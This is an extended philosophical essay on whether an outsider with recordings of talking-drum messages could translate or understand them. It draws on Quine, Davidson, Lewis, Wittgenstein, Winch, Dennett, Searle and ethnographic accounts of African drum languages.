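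This is the weakest part of the argument. Even if children have only behaviour to learn from, what they end up knowing may include more than behaviour. Doctors learn about a disease from its symptoms, but the disease is more than its symptoms. If facts about speakers' minds or brains help determine what they mean, one of two translation manuals could be wrong even if both fit all the behaviour. In an early reply, Dolan (1967) also argued that Quine's conclusion doesn't follow from his supporting analysis.

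Most of what the outsider can't work out still has a right answer. In the last section's invented example, phrase A could mean "the river is rising", "bring the canoes" or "the chief calls you to the river", and a drummer could settle which by reciting the words. Speech surrogates are a favourable case because their signals stand for particular words. There is a right answer about which Kele words a drum phrase carries, even if Quine is right that some of those words have no uniquely correct English translation.

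Signals that don't carry speech may be different, because even the drummer might be unable to say whether a pattern of beats is a report or an order.

### Swapping what the words stand for

The most precise argument that reference is open can be made with an invented language that has three names, *ka*, *lo* and *mi*, and one predicate, *zu*. On the obvious reading, *ka* refers to the chief, *lo* to the smith and *mi* to the fisherman, and *zu* means "is at the river". Today the chief and the smith are at the river and the fisherman is at home.

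The new reading gives everyone a partner. The chief's partner is the smith, the smith's is the fisherman, and the fisherman's is the chief. Each name now stands for the partner of the person it stood for before, and *zu* means "is the partner of someone at the river".

| Sentence | Obvious reading | New reading | True today on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ka zu* | The chief is at the river | The smith is the partner of someone at the river | Yes |
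| *lo zu* | The smith is at the river | The fisherman is the partner of someone at the river | Yes |
| *mi zu* | The fisherman is at the river | The chief is the partner of someone at the river | No |

The two readings give every sentence the same truth value. If we changed only the names, *lo zu* would mean that the fisherman is at the river, which is false, and *mi zu* would mean that the chief is there, which is true. Both sentences would have the wrong truth value. Changing the predicate as well corrects both.

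The readings will also agree tomorrow. If the chief goes home, *ka zu* becomes false on the obvious reading. It becomes false on the new one too, because the smith is no longer the partner of someone at the river. In general, let f be the rule that takes each thing to its partner, and suppose that no two things share a partner and that everything is the partner of something. Then for any name *a* and predicate *P*:

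a has P if and only if f(a) is the partner of something that has P

Sentences with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because these depend only on the truth of their parts. "Everyone is at the river" keeps its truth value because the partners of all the villagers are all the villagers. Quine calls f a proxy function. In one of his own examples, a cat's name stands for the whole universe minus the cat, and we adjust everything else to match.

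If people can be their own partners, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign partners to three people. One of these changes nothing, so there are five rival readings. For 200 people there are about 10³⁷⁵ rival readings.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who developed Quine's ideas, accepted the result. Williams explains in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that Davidson thought we have no grounds for saying that "Londres" refers to London rather than Sydney, so long as we make matching changes elsewhere. Williams doubts that the argument works within Davidson's own theory of meaning. *The Price of Inscrutability* argues that accepting such extreme indeterminacy about what words refer to has unacceptable consequences.

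The philosopher Jackman questions whether Davidson's approach leads to this conclusion, since an interpreter is trying to explain what people do as well as which sentences are true. Suppose a woman hears *ka zu* and takes the chief's dinner to the river. On the obvious reading, she went because she learned from the drum that he was there. On the new reading, she learned something about the smith and worked out from it where the chief was. This account is consistent, but it adds a step that the obvious reading doesn't need.

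Drum names give the outsider a better reason to reject the swap. If the log shows that the chief comes when somebody drums *ka* and stays away when somebody drums *lo*, that is evidence that *ka* is connected to the chief in a way that it isn't connected to the smith. Whether such a connection settles what a name refers to is a philosophical question, but an outsider who assumes that it does is only assuming that drummers' names work like ours.

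### Charity

Davidson called his own version of the problem radical interpretation. When someone sincerely says a sentence, they do so partly because of what they believe and partly because of what the sentence means. The interpreter knows neither the belief nor the meaning, but could work out either one from the other.

Davidson starts from the idea that an interpreter can recognise when a speaker holds a sentence true, even without understanding a word of it. The interpreter collects these cases with the circumstances in which they occur, then applies the principle of charity, which assumes that speakers are mostly right about those circumstances. This roughly fixes what the speakers believe, so the interpreter can look for a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence would be true. Davidson wanted this theory to have the form that the logician Alfred Tarski devised, in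 which a limited number of rules about words yields a truth condition for every sentence.

In the invented log, translating phrase A as "the river has risen" makes the drummers right 32 times out of 40, while "the river has not risen" makes them right eight times. The principle of charity favours the first translation, because the second implies that people who live beside a river are usually wrong about whether it has risen.

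Davidson's method begins with statements, but drummers also summon people, ask for money and insult them. The principle of charity doesn't help an outsider translate "bring the canoes", because an instruction is neither true nor false. The outsider also can't tell directly which messages a drummer believes, and has to assume that drummers generally believe what they announce.

Charity can even be misleading when a system uses as many stock phrases as Kele drumming does. The Mbole drummer in Carrington's account called a passing bicycle a canoe of oulu wood. A charitable outsider, seeing no canoe on the road, would translate the phrase as "bicycle", which conveys the message but not the literal meaning of the words. When the same phrase came up beside the river, the outsider might settle on "vehicle", which is reasonable but misses the joke of calling a bicycle a canoe.

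Davidson thought we could not interpret anyone without charity, because if we found someone wrong about nearly everything, we would have little reason to think they had beliefs on those subjects. Quine also said that the more absurd the beliefs we attribute to people, the more we should suspect our translation. But he allowed exceptions. A community might have a firm belief that we have to translate as "all rabbits are men reincarnate", because any other translation would make the rest of the manual far too complicated.

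But charity requires some idea of what the truth is. *If an alien could talk* (2026), a blog post, makes this point about a novel in which a human and an alien engineer learn to communicate. Charity would hardly help them in general conversation, because the human has little idea which truths the alien might be stating. They succeed because they begin with physics and practical tasks both need to complete. The outsider likewise shares a lot with the villagers about floods and funerals, but has no independent record of who owes whom a pig.

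Charity doesn't answer the permutation argument either, because the swapped reading makes speakers right just as often. Names and predicates do reduce the number of rules a language needs. Williams, in *Davidson on reference*, imagines a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred simple sentences. If each sentence has its own rule, and two more rules cover joining sentences, the language needs 102 rules. With one rule for each name and each predicate, it needs only a little over twenty. Similarly, if drummers could combine 200 names with a dozen messages, the outsider could replace 2,400 translations with 212. This is a good reason to divide messages into parts, but a dictionary of swapped names would be just as short.

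### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis, whose signalling game gave us the two readings of a flood warning, thought interpreters had more to guide them. *Radical interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) asks us to imagine knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his particles and what he would do in other circumstances. From this we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine these other facts, rather than to describe a practical method, and he proposed six principles that connect them.

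| Principle | What it requires | What the outsider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place | The log shows his circumstances, but we supply the reasoning and the values |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | The log shows what he does, and we assume that he does it for reasons |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say "lion" only when there is a lion, and expects the same of others | The log shows how well a phrase fits events, but only for a reading we already have in mind |
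| Generativity | A limited and fairly simple set of rules gives the meaning of every sentence | Recordings show which parts recur, and we assume that simpler rules are likelier |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes | Recordings show what drummers beat, and we assume that they are sincere |
| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or ours | This is a check for consistency, so it needs no evidence |

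None of the first five works on evidence alone. Generativity comes closest, because an outsider can find recurring parts without knowing what anyone believes. Charity depends most on Karl resembling us. Lewis suggests asking what someone who learns from experience as we do would believe if they had lived Karl's life, which is more careful than simply giving Karl our opinions. An outsider could apply this to the eight occasions when drummers beat A and the river hadn't risen. If heavy rain fell upstream each time, the drummers made a mistake that we might have made too, and A can still mean that the river is rising.

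Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour, treating speech as one kind of movement among others, and then look for meanings that made Karl's speech truthful. This order suits the outsider, whose log is mostly about things other than drumming. If villagers haul up their canoes in high water even when nobody has drummed, they presumably want to keep them, and the outsider can infer this before translating any phrases.

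Different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same action. Suppose one villager thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood that would destroy a canoe, and values the canoe at ten days' work. The expected loss is five days' work. Another villager thinks the chance is 10% but values a canoe at fifty days' work, so the expected loss is also five. Both will haul up a canoe whenever that takes less than five days' work, so an observer who records only which canoes are hauled up can't tell the two villagers' beliefs and values apart.

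Other choices could separate them, such as what each would give in exchange for a new canoe. Theorems in decision theory show that if someone's preferences are consistent and cover enough options, we can work out both the probabilities they assign to events and the values they place on outcomes. But the outsider sees only the choices that came up, a tiny part of what the theorems require. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute the more ambitious claim that an interpreter who knew every physical fact could use this method to work out what anyone believes, wants and means.

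In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by asking only about Karl, the person being interpreted, and not about others of his kind. The outsider has recordings from several villages, so he can compare drummers. If one drummer uses a phrase differently from ten others, he has probably made a mistake or is joking.

Lewis accepted that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't fix what their parts mean, and that several compromises might be equally good if no reading satisfied all six principles perfectly. But he refused to believe that two readings could both satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ about someone's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of their sentences. If anyone proved otherwise, he wrote, they would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

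Lewis called this a credo, and fairly, because no example could count against it. McCarthy found that the constraints suggested by Davidson and Lewis leave many incompatible readings of even a simple language, if they allow any, and proposed other constraints in response. That response follows Lewis's credo, but it doesn't show whether the search for constraints will ever end with a single reading.

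### Natural properties and new combinations

In the 1980s, Lewis added the constraint that, other things being equal, we should interpret people as thinking and talking about more natural properties, which group things by real similarities rather than arbitrarily. Being made of copper, for example, is more natural than being either made of copper or born on a Tuesday. "Is at the river" is then a better translation of *zu* than "is the partner of someone at the river", even though both fit the same facts.

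The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already argued that adding more theory wouldn't stop us from reinterpreting words, because we could reinterpret the new theory's words too. If someone says that "river" must refer to something natural, we can change what "natural" refers to. Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which is that the interpretation must in fact favour natural properties, whether or not anyone says so. The reply is good if some properties really are more natural than others, which many critics doubt.

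An outsider who uses this constraint has to judge which groupings are natural, and may judge badly. Quine mentions islanders who were said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They had a short sentence they would agree to on seeing either a half-brother or a pelican. If a drum phrase worked like this, an outsider who preferred tidy categories would translate it as "half-brother" and record its use for pelicans as a mistake.

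In 1975, the British philosopher Gareth Evans found a more evidence-based way to rule out some of Quine's rival translations. He looked at how words combine. Suppose people agree to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not a brown rabbit with a white foot. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", the white foot should have been enough for them to agree.

If "gavagai" means "rabbit", "white" can just mean "white". A translator who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" could say that "white" means "part of a white animal", but then people shouldn't agree to "white tail" when a brown rabbit has a white tail. If they do, the translator could give "white" one meaning before "gavagai" and another before "tail", but would need similar exceptions for other adjectives. These exceptions would also leave it unclear how speakers understand combinations they have never heard.

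Evans's argument doesn't work against the permutation, because the permutation changes every word by the same rule. "White" becomes "partner of something white" wherever it occurs, and "rabbit" becomes "partner of a rabbit". Each thing is the partner of only one thing, so something can be both the partner of something white and the partner of a rabbit only if that rabbit is white.

When drummers recombine phrases, they give an outsider the kind of evidence Evans used. In the Kele announcement about the missionary, the phrase for the white man appears first in the news that he is coming up-river and again in the instruction to take firewood to his house. An outsider who had heard the phrase only before arrivals might have translated it as "a white man is coming", but that wouldn't fit the second use, where the phrase identifies whose house it is. If the system had only fixed messages, the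 outsider would have no second use to check the translation against.

### A crossword with two solutions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated Quine's idea with a four-by-four crossword that has no black squares and two solutions.

| Clue | One solution | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Across 1: Dirty stuff | SMUT | SLOP |
| Across 5: A great human need | HOPE | LOVE |
| Across 6: To make smooth | IRON | EVEN |
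| Across 7: Movie actor | PENN | DERN |
| Down 1: Vehicle dependent on H₂O | SHIP | SLED |
| Down 2: We usually want this | MORE | LOVE |
| Down 3: Just above | UPON | OVER |
| Down 4: US state (abbreviation) | TENN | PENN |

The solutions differ in ten of the sixteen squares. Dennett composed the puzzle to allow both, so there is no answer to whether the vehicle is really a ship or a sled. We also can't mix the solutions, because SHIP fits only with HOPE beneath SMUT, and SLED only with LOVE beneath SLOP.

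A codebreaker would reply that the puzzle has two solutions only because it is tiny. Each added row must fit every column, so a second solution to a large crossword would be an extraordinary coincidence. Dennett agrees that such cases are very rare. The unicity distance is based on the same reasoning.

In the earlier example, there are about 2¹²⁴⁵ ways to match 200 phrases to 200 meanings. If each drummed phrase carries one bit of redundancy, 2,000 phrases of drumming would reduce the expected number of wrong matchings that still make sense to about 2⁻⁷⁵⁵, or practically zero.

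This calculation is a strong reply to rival translations that amount to guessing. A wrong matching produces more or less random messages, so it will eventually translate a message as a death announcement when the villagers are going fishing. But the calculation assumes that wrong readings are random, and the swapped readings in the permutation argument aren't. They begin with a correct translation and change it systematically, so they never produce a message that is false when the original was true. If the 200 phrases were the names of 200 people, there would be 200! ways to reassign them, and with matching changes to the predicates, all of them would still fit the evidence after 2,000 phrases or two million.

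*Pursuit of Truth* describes a rival translation manual, devised by Gerald Massey, that differs over whole sentences. It translates every sentence as its negation and treats speakers as denying whatever they appear to assert. If a drummer beats "the river is high and the chief is away", the rival manual translates this as "the river is not high or the chief is not away" and treats the drummer as denying it. Denying that sentence amounts to asserting the original one, so the two manuals fit the same behaviour. Quine rightly calls the reversal gratuitous, but his objection is to needless complexity, and no amount of drumming would be evidence against the rival manual.

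The codebreaker might answer that nobody drums about partners of people at the river, or sends messages by denying them. That is a sensible reason to reject such readings, but it comes from our knowledge of how people talk, not from the length of the text. The outsider loses nothing by relying on it here, even if the choice is wrong, because the rival readings predict the same drumming and behaviour.

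Plausible readings are a bigger problem for the outsider than random or contrived ones. Villagers might well drum any of the three readings of phrase A, so none of them will start to produce nonsense as the recordings get longer. To tell them apart, the outsider would need to hear phrases in new circumstances or new combinations. Bulu drumming has few regular messages, and recording the same ones for another ten years wouldn't narrow the choice.

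## Predicting the drummers and understanding them

Suppose the outsider gets past all these problems and can use the recordings so far and the state of the village to predict which phrase a drummer will beat next, who will answer and what each listener will do. Nobody could do this for a real village, but we can ask whether such a person would still lack anything.

These forecasts would include the drummers' mistakes. If a tired drummer is about to beat low where he means to beat high, the outsider expects the low stroke like any other. To recognise it as a mistake, the outsider also has to know what he should have beaten, which the forecast doesn't include.

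### The statistics of Chinese

The British philosopher Peter Winch built much of *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) on this difference. He argued that people's actions have meaning because they follow rules, and that someone can follow a rule only where it is possible to make a mistake. The sociologist Max Weber had recommended checking an interpretation of people's behaviour against statistics on how often they behave that way. Winch replied that someone could know how probable each Chinese word was without understanding Chinese, or even realising that it was a language. He thought that correcting a wrong interpretation required a better interpretation rather than more statistics.

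The imaginary outsider has much more information than word frequencies, so this example alone doesn't show that the outsider lacks anything. Winch's stronger argument is that before we can count how often something happens, we have to decide what counts as the same thing happening again. A physicist can decide this for herself, but villagers already have rules about what counts as the same message, and an outsider who ignores them will count the wrong things. Winch did allow observers to use words that the villagers don't. Economists, for example, may talk about "liquidity preference", which few people in business do, provided that the term connects with ideas those people use.

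Winch later applied his view to the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had studied. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology*, a paper on the dispute, describes what happens when a Zande oracle fails. People may say that witchcraft spoiled the poison, or that the termites were hungry and ignored the question, but they don't conclude that oracles are useless. Evans-Pritchard thought that Zande ideas about witchcraft didn't fit objective reality. Winch objected that our own idea of reality also comes from a language and a culture, and wanted to understand the Azande in their own terms.

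Two observers could predict every consultation equally well and still disagree about whether the Azande were testing a theory badly or doing something else. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog explain in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea* that, for Winch, understanding the point of a practice means seeing how it connects with the rest of people's lives. A good log would record many of those connections, so Winch's view doesn't obviously imply that an observer can't understand the practice. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Pettit (2000) finds Winch's claims about understanding individuals persuasive, but thinks Winch didn't properly establish any of his claims about society as a whole.

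### An explorer in an unknown country

Winch was applying the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines an explorer arriving in a country whose language is completely unfamiliar. He asks when we would say that the people there were giving orders, obeying them or rebelling against them, and answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to shared human behaviour. The principle of charity also makes interpretation depend on what the observer and the speakers have in common, but Wittgenstein emphasises how people act more than what they believe.

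Wittgenstein then imagines people who do ordinary things while making sounds that seem like speech. Their sounds have no regular connection with their actions, so nobody can learn the "language". Yet if we gag one of them, their actions fall into confusion. He thinks there is too little regularity for us to call it a language.

Scholars disagree about who has to share the behaviour. Raatzsch, in *Philosophical Investigations 206*, describes three readings, in which the villagers share it with one another, with the observer's people, or with all human beings. If regular behaviour among the villagers is enough, anyone can see it in a log. If the observer has to share the behaviour too, a human outsider would be better placed than a computer program with the same log.

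Raatzsch also points out that an explorer may reach one conclusion by watching and another by trying to learn. He compares this with an earlier passage in which two people from a tribe without games sit at a board and go through the moves of chess. We would say they were playing, but Raatzsch asks what would happen if we tried to play against one of them. Joining in is clearly a good test. In the case of the meaningless sounds, though, careful observation could also work, because the mutual information between the sounds and the actions would be close to zero.

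None of this depends on anything hidden in people's heads. Wittgenstein wrote that a sign on its own seems dead and asked what gives it life. Hopkins, in *Wittgenstein and the Life of Signs*, explains that Wittgenstein thought the sign's life was its use, not something a mental process gives it. Hacker (2012) similarly argues in *Two Conceptions of Language* that we learn a language by learning to take part in a community's activities with words, not by acquiring an unconscious system for calculating meanings.

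This makes it harder to say what the outsider lacks. If a sign's meaning is its use, a person who can predict every use seems to know everything about what it means. Someone who thinks understanding requires participation has to answer that the outsider lacks an ability, but anyone who knows what a drummer would beat in any situation could beat it too.

### A wink, a twitch and a rehearsal

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described two boys who each rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A camera would record the same movement from both, but the winker is communicating. Geertz, who made the example famous among anthropologists in *Thick Description* (1973), notes that the winker acts deliberately, addresses someone in particular, conveys a particular message, uses an established code and does so without the rest of the company knowing.

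An observer can't learn all this from a single movement, but might from a long record. Suppose a boy spends half his time alone, and all twenty of his contractions happen when he has company. If they were random twitches, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The observer could also see whom he was facing, and whether that person smiled while the others carried on talking.

Ryle added harder cases, including a boy who parodies the wink to amuse his friends and first practises the parody in front of a mirror. Drummers must practise too, and an apprentice rehearsing a death announcement beats the same strokes as a man announcing a death. The outsider might correctly predict that nobody will mourn. To explain why, they would have to know that the apprentice was rehearsing a death announcement, which requires knowing what a death announcement is.

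In *A confusion of tongues*, Descombes (2002) shows that Ryle and Geertz meant different things by a "thick description", such as "he is rehearsing a parody of a wink". For Ryle, it is a plain description of the movement with more information added. Geertz thought that anthropologists never have the plain description and work only with conflicting interpretations. The outsider's recordings contain only drum strokes, but a log entry such as "people hauled up their canoes" already interprets what people were doing. Ryle's account is more encouraging for the outsider, because a long enough log could contain much of the extra information.

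### Playing words without knowing it

Alexander Gelfand, the visiting drummer who played for an audience of chiefs in Ghana, tells his story in Nautilus' *Drums, Lies, and Audiotape*. He was a doctoral student in ethnomusicology who had learned royal drumming in Toronto from Kwame Obeng, a Ghanaian master drummer. In 1997 he and his wife Ingrid, a percussionist, went to study with Obeng in the town of Aburi. The language there, Twi, is tonal, and Gelfand knew that drummers could speak it on the large drums.

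Whenever the chief got up and walked around the courtyard, the drummers beat two strokes and answered them with two rolls. They were telling him to go slowly and carefully, because it is bad luck for a chief to stumble in public. An outsider might label the drumming "walking music" and would soon learn to predict it perfectly without knowing the words, the advice or the superstition.

Gelfand made a similar mistake about the smaller instruments. He had played them for years, in Toronto and elsewhere, and thought the patterns were only dance rhythms. One day, while they were moving the drums, Obeng mentioned that the patterns for the bell and the three small drums represent a conversation. It includes a question about whether someone has killed the little children, and the reply is "Just now, just now." Obeng explained that this exchange referred to human sacrifice at the palace in the old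 days.

Gelfand's case is the best evidence that someone can join in correctly and still not understand. He could play the patterns at the right moments, and had presumably learned to hear when another player got them wrong. Yet he didn't know that the patterns were words, so it would be hard to say that he understood them as Obeng did.

Gelfand's case is weaker evidence against prediction, because he could predict the playing but not what Obeng would say about it. An outsider who could predict everything said in the village, as well as every drum message and response, would know what Obeng was going to tell him, though he would still have to translate it. So how much a perfect forecaster lacks depends partly on what they can forecast. An outsider who could predict only the drumming and people's responses to it could remain in Gelfand's position permanently.

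Gelfand's other difficulty supports what Winch said about counting. At his first performance, the other drummer, Obeng's nephew Kwame Antwi, played long passages that Gelfand had never heard. Antwi insisted that these were the rhythms from their lessons, "Only faster!" For months, their Ghanaian friends said the same. When Gelfand and Ingrid persuaded Antwi to teach them the full version, he played a third version and said it was also the same. The musicologist J. H. K. Nketia, himself Akan, told them that a piece keeps its identity as long as certain elements are present, but he didn't say which.

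An outsider would probably have counted three patterns where the drummers counted one. Gelfand also considered that the extra passages might carry no words, in which case leaving them out didn't change the message, or that Obeng might have been guarding privileged knowledge. Eighteen years later, Gelfand still didn't know. He had played with these people, lived among them and questioned them, so participation doesn't guarantee understanding either.

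Even people born into the practice may not know what its symbols mean. Antwi wore a small ornament on his sandals. He knew that its name referred to a bird's egg and that it was a proverb, but he had to ask Obeng what the proverb meant.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, who composed the crossword with two solutions, gives the best-known argument that a good enough prediction of the right kind leaves nothing out. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagines Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict human behaviour by following every particle. A Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, ask her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and tell him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying wine. The Martian can predict this too, but only after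 an enormous calculation, and can't see how the human did it so easily.

Dennett thinks the Martian has missed something real. The human used what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably, Dennett sees no further question about whether the agent really has those beliefs. He later stressed that the patterns we find this way are real because they let us describe behaviour much more briefly than we could by listing every detail.

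We can estimate the saving with an invented village of 40 people. Over 100 flood warnings, a complete record of who went down to the river has 4,000 yes-or-no entries, at one bit each. Suppose half the villagers keep canoes there, and whether someone goes to the river matches whether they have a canoe in 98% of the entries. It takes 40 bits to say who has a canoe and about 570 bits to list the exceptions. The description is still far shorter than 4,000 bits if we add a sentence explaining that the drum warns of floods and that people want to save their canoes.

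But a list of who usually goes to the river also takes 40 bits, without any reference to canoes, beliefs or floods. It predicts just as well until someone sells a canoe. The intentional reading then predicts that the seller will stay at home next time and the buyer will come, while the list gets both wrong. A reading that includes meaning therefore has an advantage when circumstances change, but compactness on past data isn't enough to favour it.

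Dennett and Wittgenstein are closer here than they first seem. To use Dennett's intentional stance, we have to judge what it would be sensible to do in someone else's place, using our own sense of what is reasonable. This also lets an outsider recognise a mistake. If a drummer wants to warn people about a flood but beats a phrase that sends them into the forest, he has failed by his own standards, even if the failure was predictable.

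Reading the pattern of Gelfand's bell as mere dance music was wrong even though that reading predicted every stroke, because Obeng could state the words that the pattern carried. The bell is therefore a counterexample to Dennett's claim that when two readings predict equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is right.

### A box that emits Morse code

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a box that emits short and long pulses in a pattern that makes sense only once we know what the pulses stand for. When a single short pulse and a pair of short pulses come next to each other, the pair usually comes first. After the group long-short-long-short, the single pulse comes first. Opening the box doesn't explain this, because its wiring would allow either order.

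The box is sending English words in Morse code. The pair of short pulses is I, the single pulse is E, and the longer group is C. English spelling usually puts I before E except after C, as in "field" and "receive".

A forecaster could learn the rule from the pulses and predict well without having heard of English. But if someone fed the box German text, which is full of words like *ein*, the rule would often fail even though nothing inside the box had changed. Only someone who knew what the pulses stood for could have predicted this failure.

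Pylyshyn concluded that explaining signals sometimes requires mentioning what they represent. The explanation in his example only has to mention letters, because the spelling rule is about letters. A person could know that the pulses stood for English letters without understanding a sentence of English.

A better example is a message that people can send in different ways. Suppose villagers bring firewood to the same house whether someone drums the request, whistles it or shouts it. They respond the same way to very different sounds because the sounds carry the same words. A model that didn't represent what the signals share would have to learn each kind separately. It would also give no basis for predicting that people who had only ever heard a message drummed would respond to it when someone whistled it. So a model that explains the villagers' behaviour well and also predicts new cases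 will probably contain something that works like meaning, even if the outsider who built it never calls it that.

### Rule books and lookup tables

The outsider might get the predictions from a computer and understand none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes John Searle's thought experiment, first published in 1980, about a person in this position. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions to produce answers so good that the people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese.

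Searle argued that running the right program isn't enough to understand a language. The man runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand it just by running the program either, since the computer has nothing that the man lacks.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the symbols and the notes he makes. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

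Defenders of a related view, the virtual mind reply, say it is a mistake to look for the understanding in the man. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher David Cole imagines questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or express his opinions. If running the program created any understanding, it would belong to someone other than the man following the instructions. This reply doesn't prove that such a mind exists, but it shows that the man's ignorance can't settle whether there is any understanding.

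In a similar 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Mickevich's hero thinks this proves that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking. It does show that none of the students needed to understand the sentence. Similarly, an outsider who reads correct forecasts off a screen might not understand the drums, whether or not the program does.

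The man in the room also lacks the outsider's log, which partly connects the signals to the world, though at second hand. Some critics agree with Searle about the room but think that a computer with cameras, microphones and arms could connect its symbols to the world, much as a child does.

The philosopher Ned Block described a still simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It has a table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. To reply, it looks up the conversation so far and gives the response listed next. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had suggested a similar machine in 1956. Block said his machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are.

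The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. A drum system with 200 phrases has 200⁵, or 320 billion, possible sequences of five phrases. Even if only one in a thousand made sense, the table would need replies to 320 million sequences. Someone who recorded 100 phrases a day for 30 years would have only about 1.1 million phrases. An outsider who reliably predicted the response to new sequences couldn't be looking them up in the log, and must have found something more general.

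Block could accept all this, because he was asking what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. The size of the table matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a real forecaster understands. It is less reassuring in the Bulu case, because a short table would cover nearly all their drumming, and an outsider could predict it well with very little understanding. Some villagers, such as those in Mekomba who recognised the call to church, may use much the same table.

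### Tests of understanding

We can't expect anyone to forecast the drumming perfectly, so in practice we would have to test the outsider in other ways, such as asking them to tell a mistake from a new usage. Wittgenstein thought an observer could often recognise mistakes, even in a language they didn't know, because people behave in a characteristic way when they correct a slip of the tongue. If a drummer breaks off, goes back and beats the phrase again with one stroke changed, he has probably corrected himself. A new usage is likely to spread instead. When the Mbole drummer first called a bicycle a canoe, an outsider might have thought it was a mistake, but would have changed their mind after other drummers did the same.

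An observer could therefore pass this test without taking part, though users would usually know sooner. Observers would do worse where people are polite. Gelfand played badly at rituals and funerals for months, and the chiefs and officials told him "well done" every time. An observer who relied on their reactions would have concluded he was playing correctly.

New messages are a better test, and an outsider can pass this one too. Before seeing how the villagers respond, the outsider writes down what an unfamiliar combination of phrases means. If they have heard the phrase for the white man's house in requests for firewood, and the phrase for manioc elsewhere, they should be able to interpret a request to take manioc to his house. Judging how well they could compose a message is harder. A drummer might describe an aeroplane in several acceptable ways, so an outsider's phrase could differ from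 the drummer's without being wrong. Someone would have to drum it to the villagers to find out whether they understood it.

We might also ask why a drummer used one phrase for a death and another for a funeral feast. An observer could give a good answer, perhaps better than many users could. Antwi couldn't explain his own sandals, and Wittgenstein pointed out that everyone's reasons run out eventually, and then we can say only that this is what we do. But a reason that fits the log may not be the drummer's own. The surest way to check is to ask him, which requires conversation. Even then, he may refuse to answer, or mislead us, as Gelfand suspected Obeng of doing.

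By definition, an outsider must participate to drum a reply that users accept. Listeners shouldn't know who is drumming, or they might be kind to the outsider, as Gelfand's audience was. The message should also have a result that luck or politeness is unlikely to produce. Carrington's friends used a guitar to tell a man which person was hiding a coin. An outsider could try the same by drum, with ten people in the ring and the coin hidden again each time. Three successes in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand tries.

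Anyone who passed would show that they could use the system, at least to say where a coin was. A perfect forecaster should also pass, because they would know what a drummer would beat in their place. Taking part is therefore excellent evidence of understanding, but this test gives no reason to think that understanding consists in taking part.

The Mbole passer-by who hears the request owes the drummer a gift, while the outsider who forecasts the drumming from a log owes nothing. But this obligation seems more a part of belonging to the village than of understanding its drums. A villager who moves to a distant city and never hears from home again no longer owes the drummer a gift, but would still understand the request.

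## Checking that users rely on the pattern an observer found

A drummer who has been beating announcements for an hour gets tired, and the gaps between his strokes grow slightly longer. An outsider with accurate timings could estimate from the tempo how long he has been playing, and perhaps predict when he will rest. But the villagers bring firewood whether he beats the request quickly or slowly, so the recording contains information about his fatigue that no listener acts on.

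The size of a difference doesn't show whether it matters. Gaps that differ by about 20 milliseconds help Bora listeners tell one word from another, but a tired drummer might slow down by that much without anyone caring. The outsider has to find out whether listeners would act differently if the tempo changed, which a playback experiment could test by playing one message at two speeds. The answer may also depend on the listener, since an apprentice who waits for the drumming to slow before taking over is using the tempo even if nobody else does.

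### The experimenter's code and the brain's

Neuroscientists face this problem whenever they say that a neuron encodes something. They might show an animal a bar at various angles and count the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it produces. If the count depends on the angle, they can estimate the angle from the spikes. Brette (2019) argues in *Neural coding* that such a code is usually a relation that only the experimenter knows, because they chose the bar and recorded its angle. The rest of the brain has the spikes but no separate record of the bar.

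His simplest example is the heart. Its cells also produce spikes, and they fire faster when we run, so an observer could estimate running speed from them. Yet hardly anyone would say that the heart encodes running speed. The spikes make the heart beat, but nothing in the body needs to work out running speed from them.

Many sensory neurons also adapt, firing less when a stimulus stays the same. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when a loud sound begins and 20 times a second a little later, while a quiet sound makes it fire 20 times a second from the start. The experimenter knows which sound is playing and can allow for the change. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, a series on his blog, Brette asks how a receiver could work out from the spikes alone how far the neuron has adapted. Other neurons might supply that information, but someone would have to show that they do.

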